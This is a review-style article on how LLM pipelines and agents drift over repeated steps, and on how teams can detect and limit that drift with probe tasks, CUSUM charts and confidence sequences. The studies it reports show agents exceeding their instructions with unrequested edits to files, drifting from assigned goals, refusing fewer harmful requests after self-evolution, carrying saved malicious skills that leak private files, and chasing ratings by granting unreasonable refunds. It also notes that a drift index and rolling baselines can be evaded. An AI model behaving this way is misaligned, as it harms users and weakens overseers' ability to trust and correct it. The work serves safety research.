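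The harness made a large difference. GPT-5.5 passed 14% of the tasks with a fixed set of document tools, 52% when it could run commands in a terminal, and 67% in OpenAI's Codex harness with written guidance on handling each file type. This supports Willison's criticism, since the model was the same each time. But the best harness for one model wasn't always the best for another. Qwen3.6-27B passed 48% of the tasks in the terminal and only 21% in Codex with the same guidance.

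*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) examines unrequested changes more closely. On 50 easy tasks, Codex, whose recorded model labels included GPT-6 Sol, made the requested change every time but passed only 42. In all eight failures, a hidden worksheet had become visible. That may be harmless, and it can happen only once to a given worksheet, so it wouldn't accumulate over repeated edits.

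Other unwanted changes could do more harm later. In one task, an agent called WorkBuddy produced the correct values but, according to its operator, replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number. The average will be wrong once someone changes the underlying data. In another, the agent updated a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

None of the three agents passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which involved linked changes to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. An agent had to satisfy every check to pass, and Wu and Wu acknowledge that their checks may reject legitimate alternatives. Codex did earn an average partial score of 51 out of 100. But the results show that recent agents still make changes outside the request. To find out how these changes accumulate, someone would have to run current agents and harnesses through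 a long chain like the one in DELEGATE-52.

### Repeated translation and rephrasing

Researchers have run the children's game of telephone with language models, having them repeatedly translate or paraphrase a text and then comparing the last version with the first. These experiments give models more freedom than DELEGATE-52 does, because translating or paraphrasing requires choosing new words for the whole text.

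Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received the fine. After 100, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

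The researchers measured this distortion by having another model break each version into individual statements and check them against the original. They also measured how closely the wording matched. The texts were preserved best with French, German and Dutch, and generally worst with Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. Llama-3.1-8B preserved facts better than Mistral-7B.

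When the researchers mixed several languages and models in one chain, the facts disappeared quickly. By the tenth round, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the statements, and by the hundredth only 4%. The curve levelled off only because so few supported statements remained.

A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details reduced the distortion, as did a temperature close to zero, which makes the output nearly repeatable. In a test with French, factual accuracy then fell slightly in the first two rounds and stayed level afterwards. Accuracy can level off because, if a model always gives the same output for the same input, a text that comes back unchanged from one round trip will come back unchanged from every later one. Any errors from the earlier rounds remain, however. Both tests used Llama on 30 news articles, so they don't show how much the same measures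 would help a current model with a long document.

In another test, models were told to rephrase texts repeatedly while keeping their full meaning. The wording changed rapidly. Facts were lost more steadily, and that loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Chains that alternated between models lost more than chains that used a single model.

### Do texts drift towards a typical form?

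Models may also push different texts in the same direction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* with chains of 50 steps, using models that are now old. They started from 20 texts and asked the models to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from them. At every step they measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

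final = *I* + *s* × initial.

If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same predicted value, *I*, wherever it began. If *s* is 1 and *I* is 0, each text keeps its own value. If *s* is between 0 and 1, the initial and final values are equal at *I*/(1−*s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor, and texts move towards this point from either side. Suppose that *I* is 60 words and *s* is 0.4, which puts the attractor at 100 words. A text of 200 words would then end at 140 words, and one of 50 words would end at 80.

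This resembles the pull back described in the previous section, except that the text moves towards a form the model tends to produce rather than towards the original. It can therefore stop changing while still far from its source.

The pull was stronger with more open-ended instructions, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The texts' properties after many steps also often differed significantly from those after one step. These measures don't show whether the facts stayed the same, since a text can keep its tone and length even if every name in it changes.

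### An instruction that hid the distortion

The wording of the task can also make a chain look more faithful than it otherwise would. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of social simulations with language models, repeats an earlier telephone experiment in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message in their own words "as accurately as possible". The reviewers ran the experiment with that instruction, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible, then measured how closely each message matched the original's meaning.

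The meaning decayed significantly faster when the prompt didn't ask for accuracy. The earlier result therefore depended partly on the prompt and didn't show how faithfully the agents would pass on a message without that instruction. Mohamed and colleagues likewise found that stricter prompts preserve more.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports no statistically significant difference between the agents with no instruction about accuracy and those told to be inaccurate, but the *p*-value of 0.079 is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to conclude that the two groups behaved alike. The earlier result is more useful to someone building a pipeline, because it suggests that a test whose prompts ask for accuracy may underestimate the drift in a working system whose prompts do not.

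## Do an agent's goals, memory and code also drift?

An agent's goals, notes and code can drift, just as documents can, though the evidence is uneven. Recent models mostly keep to a clearly stated goal even under pressure, but agents that keep extending their own code usually make it messier. Agents that learn from experience can also become less safe without anyone intending it.

### Do agents abandon their goals under pressure?

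Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal drift by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent also received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read that competitors were earning more. None of the messages included an instruction to change goals, but if the agent began to shift towards the other goal, later articles praised the change.

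The researchers sorted the stocks into those that served the assigned goal and those that served the competing one. They then compared the share of its budget the agent put into the first group with and without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. With profit as the goal, scores were above 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and between 0.5 and 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. With emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The difference may reflect the models' own preferences or the wording of the messages. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

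In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a target and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones, so an agent could buy the right stocks every quarter and still hold a portfolio that served its old goal.

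To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. In most cases drift fell sharply, so the length of the history explains little of it. In another variation, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, and drift grew with the number of such replies. This fits the idea that models continue patterns in their history, which is also how Sinha and colleagues explain self-conditioning. But most of the underlying correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

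### Do newer models inherit drift from others?

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading simulation with newer models and explicit instructions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The score reflected only the current portfolio, so an agent that corrected itself could return to zero.

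The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. They had ten more steps to return to the original goal. The researchers also ran the test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first.

| Model taking over | Trading | Emergency room |
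|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Consistently returned to the goal | Returned to the goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to return to it | Returned to the goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Drifted further | Returned to the goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept some of the drift |

These scores measure how closely an agent follows its instructions, not whether the outcome is good. In the emergency-room test, for example, an agent that "drifts" is treating the sickest patients first.

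GPT-5.1 was the only model to resist drift consistently across the trading tests. In the hardest test, each model took over from GPT-4o mini, which had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and failed to switch back properly. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Some of this may be misunderstanding rather than drift, because GPT-5-mini had trouble in the takeover test until the instructions specified that the budget included stocks it already held.

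An agent's own history can have the same effect. When researchers reversed the goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. With reasoning, Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. A short test would not have predicted these results. When given two contradictory instructions at the start, Qwen3-235B followed the system's instruction more often than Gemini did, yet it was more prone to drift.

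Both simulations offer a choice between two goals, which makes drift easy to score. For more open-ended work, *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical patterns into a goal drift index.

### Why did an agent's notes suddenly collapse?

Many agents keep a file of lessons from earlier tasks and read it before each new task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working through AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. At every step, a language model rewrote the agent's whole file of lessons.

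| | Length of notes (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 0 | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 | 57.1% |

The file lost more than 99% of its length in one step, and the agent did worse than it would have with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and attribute it to models' tendency to compress a long text when rewriting it in full. As with the critical failures in DELEGATE-52, most of the damage came at once. It would be hard to undo, because the next rewrite would start from the remaining 122 tokens.

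Their alternative stores the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, one model draws lessons from what happened and another turns them into a few new entries, which ordinary code adds to the file. Since no model has to reproduce the old entries, a bad update can't erase them by accident. The file can still shrink, because a separate step removes near-duplicate entries. The editing tools that Simon Willison described work on the same principle.

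The agent averaged 42.4% on AppWorld without notes, 51.9% with full rewriting and 56.1% with separate entries. A preliminary round of learning raised the score with separate entries to 59.5%. Full rewriting was still better than having no notes, despite the risk of collapse. The method that used separate entries also changed how the agent drew its lessons, so the entries may not account for all of the improvement.

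Storing notes as separate entries protects good notes but doesn't stop an agent from adding bad ones. On a test of labelling terms in financial filings, the model scored 70.7% without notes. Agents that kept notes but received no correct answers to learn from did worse, scoring 67.3% with separate entries and 68.3% with full rewriting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends on reliable feedback.

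An agent can also lose useful notes when newer ones replace them. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes an agent that could save only a limited number of skills. As its tasks shifted from geometry to number theory, it gradually overwrote the skills that had helped with geometry. Testing the agent only on its latest tasks would not reveal this loss.

### Code that works but gets harder to change

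A program can pass all its tests and still have a structure that makes it hard to change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured both test results and code structure as 15 models repeatedly extended their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for more languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

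No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so one old fault can make every later stage fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only the new tests were counted, and 66.8% when only tests of the main functions were counted.

Across the models, the share of stages with all main functions working fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. This doesn't prove that the earlier code caused the decline, because later requirements may be harder and an agent that crashed scored zero on every remaining stage.

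The structural measures are more direct. Orlanski and colleagues define erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions, meaning those with more than 10 independent paths. A function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a complexity of 200, and the ten small ones have a combined complexity of 200. Only the large function exceeds the limit, so erosion is 50%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns.

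Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, repeating the same code for each of seven options.

Human code also erodes, but less than the agents' code. Across 473 public Python repositories, erosion averaged 34%, compared with 68% for the agents, and it rose over time in 53% of the repositories. Erosion grew about five times as fast per stage in the agents' code as per sampled commit (a saved change) in the human code, but this comparison is rough because a stage and a commit aren't equal amounts of work.

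Newer models were not consistently better. Average erosion fell from 64% for GPT 5.3 Codex to 49% for GPT 5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7.

Asking for cleaner code generally lowered the starting level but did not stop the rise. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Better structure did not lead to more passed tests in this benchmark, perhaps because no problem has more than eight stages, which leaves little time for the benefits to show.

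### Do self-improving agents become less safe?

A self-improving agent usually keeps the changes that raise its scores, and if the scores don't measure safety, nothing stops safety from declining. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their memory, tools, workflow or underlying model.

In the memory experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and saved the strategies it had learned. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of such requests before the repairs and 54.4% afterwards, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The only change was the notes added to its prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%.

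Improving a workflow had a similar effect. After 20 rounds of automatic search for a better way to solve coding problems, the best workflow made three attempts and combined them into one answer. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step could favour the most detailed attempt, which made answers to harmful requests more harmful.

The decline can be gradual or sudden. When two small models trained themselves on coding tasks they had invented, their safety scores fell steadily over 200 steps. A customer-service agent behaved safely until about round 60 of 100, then abruptly got worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. Logs from Shao and colleagues support this explanation, but the size of the drop is uncertain because each check used only ten test questions.

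*MemEvoBench* (2026), a later test, also points to feedback as a cause. It gave agents memories that contained misleading content and measured how often this led to unsafe behaviour. Without biased user feedback, the average rate was high from the start but showed no clear upward trend over three rounds (75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%). When biased feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour, the rate climbed from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%.

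### Can ordinary memories cause harm?

A growing memory can make an agent less safe even without misleading content or an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had summarised two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that was in neither original email.

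Such violations may rise over time because of the agent's memory, but also because its work is getting more sensitive. To separate these causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the memory at different points and tested each copy with the same questions. The agent could not add to its memory during these tests. They also put every question to the same model without memory, and counted a violation only if that model answered safely and the unsafe content came from the memory.

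These violations became more frequent as the memory grew, both in office assistants and in agents with access to a user's files and tools. Shuffling the agent's experiences made little difference, so the memory's content seems to matter more than its order. Some of the questions had already produced violations in a pilot run, which exaggerates the rates, but violations also rose on randomly chosen questions, at a lower level. The count also leaves out any violations that memory prevented.

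Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied what happens when some of an agent's experience is malicious. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and save it as the standard setup. Many tasks later, when someone asks for the standard setup in a new session, the agent follows the saved skill and leaks the files again.

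The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences that alternated malicious tasks with related ordinary ones. Each sequence ended with three ordinary tasks in a new session, where only the saved skills remained. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, so the experiment shows that harm can persist, but not how often normal use would produce it. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

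A developer who looked only at usefulness could easily choose one of the riskier methods. Learning raised performance on ordinary tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also made agents complete more of the malicious tasks in 17.

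## Why are small changes missed, and how can they be detected?

Some drift goes unnoticed because nobody measures it, such as a loss of safety in agents that developers judge only by their usefulness. People who look for errors can also miss them, because a later step may turn an error into something hard to check, a handoff may leave out evidence of the error, or a small loss may look like ordinary variation between runs.

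### How a false figure becomes hard to catch

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted false figures in a chain of four agents to see what happens to an error as it moves through a pipeline. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews it for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the last three never see the filings.

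In one example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The third writes that Boeing faced significant cost pressure, and the reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures across 140 questions, just after the first stage. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. To find the errors in each agent's output, they had GPT-4o search for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and separately used a simple program to compare the numbers with the correct ones.

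| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Written report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest fall came at the first handoff, where figures turned into calculations. To check an 8.3% increase, a reader has to work out which two numbers produced it. The review changed little because the reviewer mostly edits. At the end, neither method found 23.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar count these as surviving undetected, but some of the false figures may have dropped out of the text.

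A stronger model finds more errors, but not all of them. Even at the first stage, where errors are easiest to find, the best model tested, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87% of them. Errors in percentages were easier to find than errors in dollar amounts, because a large error in a percentage often looks absurd, while a wrong cost figure for a large company can be plausible, and a model can't rule it out without the filing.

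### Does it help to check earlier?

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar placed a check at every handoff between agents. A program compared the figures with the correct values and reported any errors to the next agent. With these checks, 16.2% of the false figures remained in the final reports, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no checks.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their comparison is biased against the late check, because no agent could correct the report afterwards, so flagging errors could hardly reduce the number that survived. Better evidence for checking early is that the first gate alone caught 75.4% of the false figures, and adding the other two raised this to only 76.9%.

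They also report an escape rate for each gate, meaning the share of false figures that it missed. The rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, but the last one is misleading. The confidence intervals imply that Singh and Pawar divided by all 346 errors for every gate, although most of the false figures had disappeared by the third gate and only about a quarter still appeared in the written report. The rates are roughly 22%, 26% and 57% if they count only the false figures still present at each gate. Errors still became harder to catch at later gates, but by less than the published rates suggest.

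The gates also made the reports look worse. A language model that judged only internal consistency gave the gated reports 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the reports checked only at the end. Choosing by this score alone would have favored the reports with more false figures. In about a third of the cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the false figure but didn't insert the correct one, which left a gap.

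These results come from large numerical errors and a program that already had the right answers. Singh and Pawar did not test errors below 5%, and a gate that tolerates differences of up to 2% would miss errors smaller than that.

### What an agent doesn't learn when it delegates

When an agent hands part of its work to another, it may get no information about what went wrong along the way. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web itself with a main agent that passed its questions to helpers and received only their final answers. The questions asked for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, GDP growth rates and the launch years of products. The table gives average accuracy for four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

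| | Facts from before the models' training cutoff | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Main agent had to delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Main agent could choose to delegate | 74% | 64% |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy when the models might be able to answer without looking anything up, but lowered it by 9 to 11 points when they had to look up the answer. The gap was wider when a website had refused access to a page, with single agents answering about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory and 52% when it was optional. A single agent receives the refusal directly and can try another source, whereas a main agent can respond to it only if the helper reports it.

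Hidden failures probably explain only part of the loss. When Stojanovska and colleagues told helpers to report pages they could not open, GPT-5's accuracy on GDP questions when it had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it achieved alone. Another model's accuracy, that of gpt-oss-120b, fell from 73% to 64%.

The main agent can also distort the question. Asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its helper to find the year of a song with the same title. The helper correctly answered 2015. A check of the helper's work would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the request.

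Drug development experts interviewed for *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026) also warned that steps which look correct can still combine into a bad result. When a system ranks hospitals for a clinical trial, for example, one component may extract the trial's requirements correctly and another may retrieve the right enrolment history, but the ranking will still mislead if the handoff omits the hospitals' current capacity. This example is only illustrative, but it suggests that reviewers should compare what passes between steps with the original request.

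### Choosing a fixed reference and probe tasks

Checks like these look for individual errors. To detect gradual drift, a team also needs to measure the pipeline repeatedly against a fixed reference. That takes a set of probe tasks, a way to measure distance from the reference, an estimate of the noise and a rule for raising an alarm.

The reference has to come from before the drift begins, which can be very early. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested drift detectors on long conversations. In one study, the best configuration detected only 6.7% of the drifts. In another, the conversations meant to show normal behaviour were getting worse from the first turn, so a detector that learned its baseline from them would treat the decline as normal.

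A rolling baseline, calculated from recent results, has the same weakness because gradual drift becomes part of it. Someone can also move it deliberately by making a series of changes that are each too small to raise an alarm.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed baseline is harder to use when an agent is supposed to learn, because the agent's behaviour should then move away from it. For such an agent, it makes more sense to monitor what should stay the same, such as refusals of harmful requests or accuracy on old tasks, than to treat every change as drift.

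Probe tasks are tasks that stay the same and that a team runs through the pipeline at regular intervals. Everyday work is a poor substitute because its difficulty changes, as it did in Serval's ledger experiment. A few precautions make the probes more reliable:

- The probes should use the pipeline's normal prompts, since a special request for accuracy can hide drift.
- Some probes should cover work the pipeline no longer does often, in case it has lost the skills for it.
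- The team should run the probes on a copy of the system, so that the agent can't save them in its memory. For the same reason, the process that selects new versions shouldn't see them, or it may favour versions that do well only on the probes.
- The intermediate results should be kept as well as the final answer, since errors are often easier to find there.

A team can also plant known errors, as Singh and Pawar did, to see how many its checks catch. Without this test, a lack of alerts may mean either that nothing is drifting or that the monitor doesn't work.

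### Measuring distance and noise

The right distance measure depends on the content. For a ledger, it could be the share of entries whose amounts have changed. For an agent that handles harmful requests, it could be the share it refuses. A general similarity score is convenient but can miss serious damage, as DELEGATE-52 showed. Even numerical comparisons need care. Singh and Pawar allowed a 2% difference at their gates so that rounding $71.2 billion to $71 billion would not count as an error, but their program still failed to match some figures because one version wrote 71200 and another $71.2B.

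The next step is to find the noise floor by running the unchanged reference system several times on the probe tasks. The average score becomes the baseline, and the standard deviation, σ, shows how much scores typically vary. Too few runs can give a badly wrong estimate of σ. If scores follow a normal distribution, five runs have about a 9% chance of giving an estimate less than half the true value. A limit set at three estimated standard deviations from the average would then be less than 1.5 true standard deviations away, and an unchanged system would trigger a false alarm at least once every seven or eight checks on average.

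*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, warns that people respond to false alarms with unnecessary adjustments, which make the process more variable. In a pipeline, a false alarm wastes time and can prompt an unnecessary repair, which is another edit that may itself cause drift.

A team also cannot safely reuse alarm settings from another system. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool that checks clinical risk models for unfairness between groups of patients, applied the same settings to data from three random starting points. One produced all 27 false alarms, and another produced seven of the eight missed detections. *KAISEN* recommends choosing an acceptable false alarm rate first, then setting the threshold with data from the system to be monitored.

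### An alarm that adds up small losses

The simplest alarm rule, the Shewhart chart, applies to each score separately and raises an alarm if the score is more than 3σ from the baseline. Scores from an unchanged system fall outside these limits 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 checks. If the average drops by 1σ and stays there, the lower limit is only 2σ below the new average. Scores then fall outside the limits about 2.3% of the time, so the drop takes about 44 checks on average to trigger an alarm.

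This rule is slow because it forgets every earlier result. Ten slightly low scores in a row would be strong evidence of a drop, but each of them is inside the limits. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. To watch for losses, let *z*(*t*) be the amount by which the score at check *t* falls below the baseline, measured in standard deviations. The running total is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*),

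starting from zero. The chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, *h*. The allowance *k* removes a little at each check, so that random variation doesn't build up, and the total never goes below zero, so a long run of good scores can't hide a later decline.

Suppose the baseline is 90 points, σ is 2 points, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5. The table shows invented scores for a pipeline that gets worse after the third check.

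| Check | Score | Loss in standard deviations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 89 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 87 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 89 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 86 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 88 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 87 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 90 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 86 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 88 | 1.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No score comes near the three-sigma limit of 84, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at check 11. Its total has been above zero since check 4, which suggests the change began around then.

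### How quickly does each rule work?

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates the average number of checks before an alarm under each rule, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 for the CUSUM. The statistical software maker JMP supplies the row for a change of 0.25σ. The figures apply to charts that detect both rises and falls, which requires a second running total for a CUSUM.

| Lasting change in the average | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM |
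|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a change of 1σ in about 10 runs, compared with 44 for the simple rule, and gives fewer false alarms. Averaging five runs at each check reduces the simple rule's total to about 22 runs (4.5 checks), which is still more than the CUSUM needs.

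The allowance *k* determines which changes the chart detects fastest. According to university slides on *Statistical Process Control* (2026), *k* should be half the size of the change to be detected, so 0.5 is the usual choice for a change of 1σ. With a smaller *k*, the chart detects smaller changes sooner but reacts more slowly to large ones.

The single-score limit is still useful because it detects changes of 3σ or more faster than the running total does. In DELEGATE-52, most of the damage came from sudden large failures, so a team that edits documents would benefit from using both rules. After a repair, the team can start the running total at *h*/2 instead of zero. If the repair didn't work and the average is still 1σ off, the alarm comes after about 6 checks rather than 10, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

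The figures in the table assume a single lasting change, but cumulative drift often grows. In the worked example from the first section, each revision lost 0.8 points. With a σ of 2 points, and ignoring random variation in individual scores, a CUSUM against the original would raise an alarm at the sixth revision and a three-sigma limit at the eighth. But a CUSUM doesn't solve the problem with a rolling reference. Each revision is on average at most 0.4σ worse than its predecessor, which is less than the allowance of 0.5σ, so the running total keeps falling back towards zero.

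Monitoring many measures at once increases the number of false alarms. Twenty independent three-sigma charts would together raise a false alarm about once every 19 checks. Raj Shekhar Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five common drift detectors and found that a standard correction for multiple tests reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes. A team therefore does better monitoring a few well-chosen measures than everything it can record.

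### Why can't a team just keep looking at the results?

Suppose a team compares a new version with the reference, calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference after every run, and plans to stop as soon as the interval excludes zero. Each additional check increases the risk of a false alarm. If the versions are equally good, that risk is 5% with a single check, about 14% with five equally spaced checks, and about 19% with ten.

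An ordinary interval is valid only if the team fixes the number of runs before it sees any data. A confidence sequence removes this condition. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, that satisfies

P(the true value lies inside every interval, for all *t* ≥ 1) ≥ 95%.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval guarantees 95% coverage for each *t* separately. With a confidence sequence, the 95% guarantee covers all the intervals at once, so the team can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

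The price is a wider interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple version for observations with a standard deviation of 1 and roughly normal noise:

average ± 1.7 √[(ln ln(2*t*) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / *t*],

where α is 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, this gives a margin of about 0.8 points after 100 runs, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues also describe methods that take more computing but keep the intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

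A confidence sequence works well for judging one candidate, because the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however long the test lasts. A CUSUM is better suited to permanent monitoring, because a confidence sequence averages over everything since the start. If a pipeline ran without drift for 400 checks and then dropped by 1σ, the confidence sequence formula above would need about 90 more checks to detect the drop, while a CUSUM would need about 10. However, a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes.

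### Can one index measure drift?

It would be convenient to monitor a single number that covers every kind of drift. The Goal Drift Index from Sahoo and colleagues is an attempt at this. It compares an agent's current answer with its first one, so it uses a fixed reference, and it takes a weighted average of four distances:

| What changes | How the index measures it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Angle between embeddings of the two answers | 0.38 |
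| Pattern across recent answers | Distance between two collections of embeddings | 0.29 |
| Structure | Differences in length, line count, lists and code blocks | 0.21 |
| Wording | Difference in word frequencies | 0.12 |

People labelled a set of answers as drifted or not, and the researchers chose the four weights and the threshold (0.44) that best reproduced those labels. The calibration used 18 tasks with three rounds of revision each, although another passage of the paper gives the number as six. Either is a small sample for setting four weights and a threshold.

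In the main test, Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering, for up to 20 rounds. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Quality scores rose by 18% in coding and 17% in mathematics, but by only 4% in truthfulness. Sahoo and colleagues take this as evidence that their safeguards keep drift under control, but they didn't run the same tasks without the safeguards, so drift might have stayed as low without them.

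The way the index adds up its parts can also hide a large change in meaning. The meaning score runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated texts typically score about 0.5, which contributes only 0.19 to the total. Having no words in common would add another 0.12. An answer with an unrelated meaning and entirely different words would therefore reach 0.31, still below the threshold, unless its structure or the pattern of recent answers had changed too. Conversely, turning a paragraph into a bulleted list raises the index even if no facts change.

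On the truthfulness tasks, average drift was 0.354, well below the threshold, but separate checks recorded 170 violations of the rules for acceptable answers, including 91 fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. A team that uses such an index still needs separate pass-or-fail checks for details that must not be lost, such as an amount, a deadline or a termination clause.

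## Which designs limit how far a pipeline can drift?

Monitoring can reveal drift, but stopping it requires changing the pipeline. Developers can keep errors from building up by having a step work from the original source, restricting what it may change, testing its output before anything else uses it, or restoring a saved version when a test fails. All of these methods have drawbacks and let some errors through.

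### Going back to the source

Suppose a pipeline writes ten summaries of a report, and each summary loses 2% of the facts in the text the model reads. If the model writes each summary from the previous one, the tenth contains about 82% of the report's facts. If it writes each summary from the report itself, the tenth contains 98%, because the losses don't accumulate, even though the model is no more accurate.

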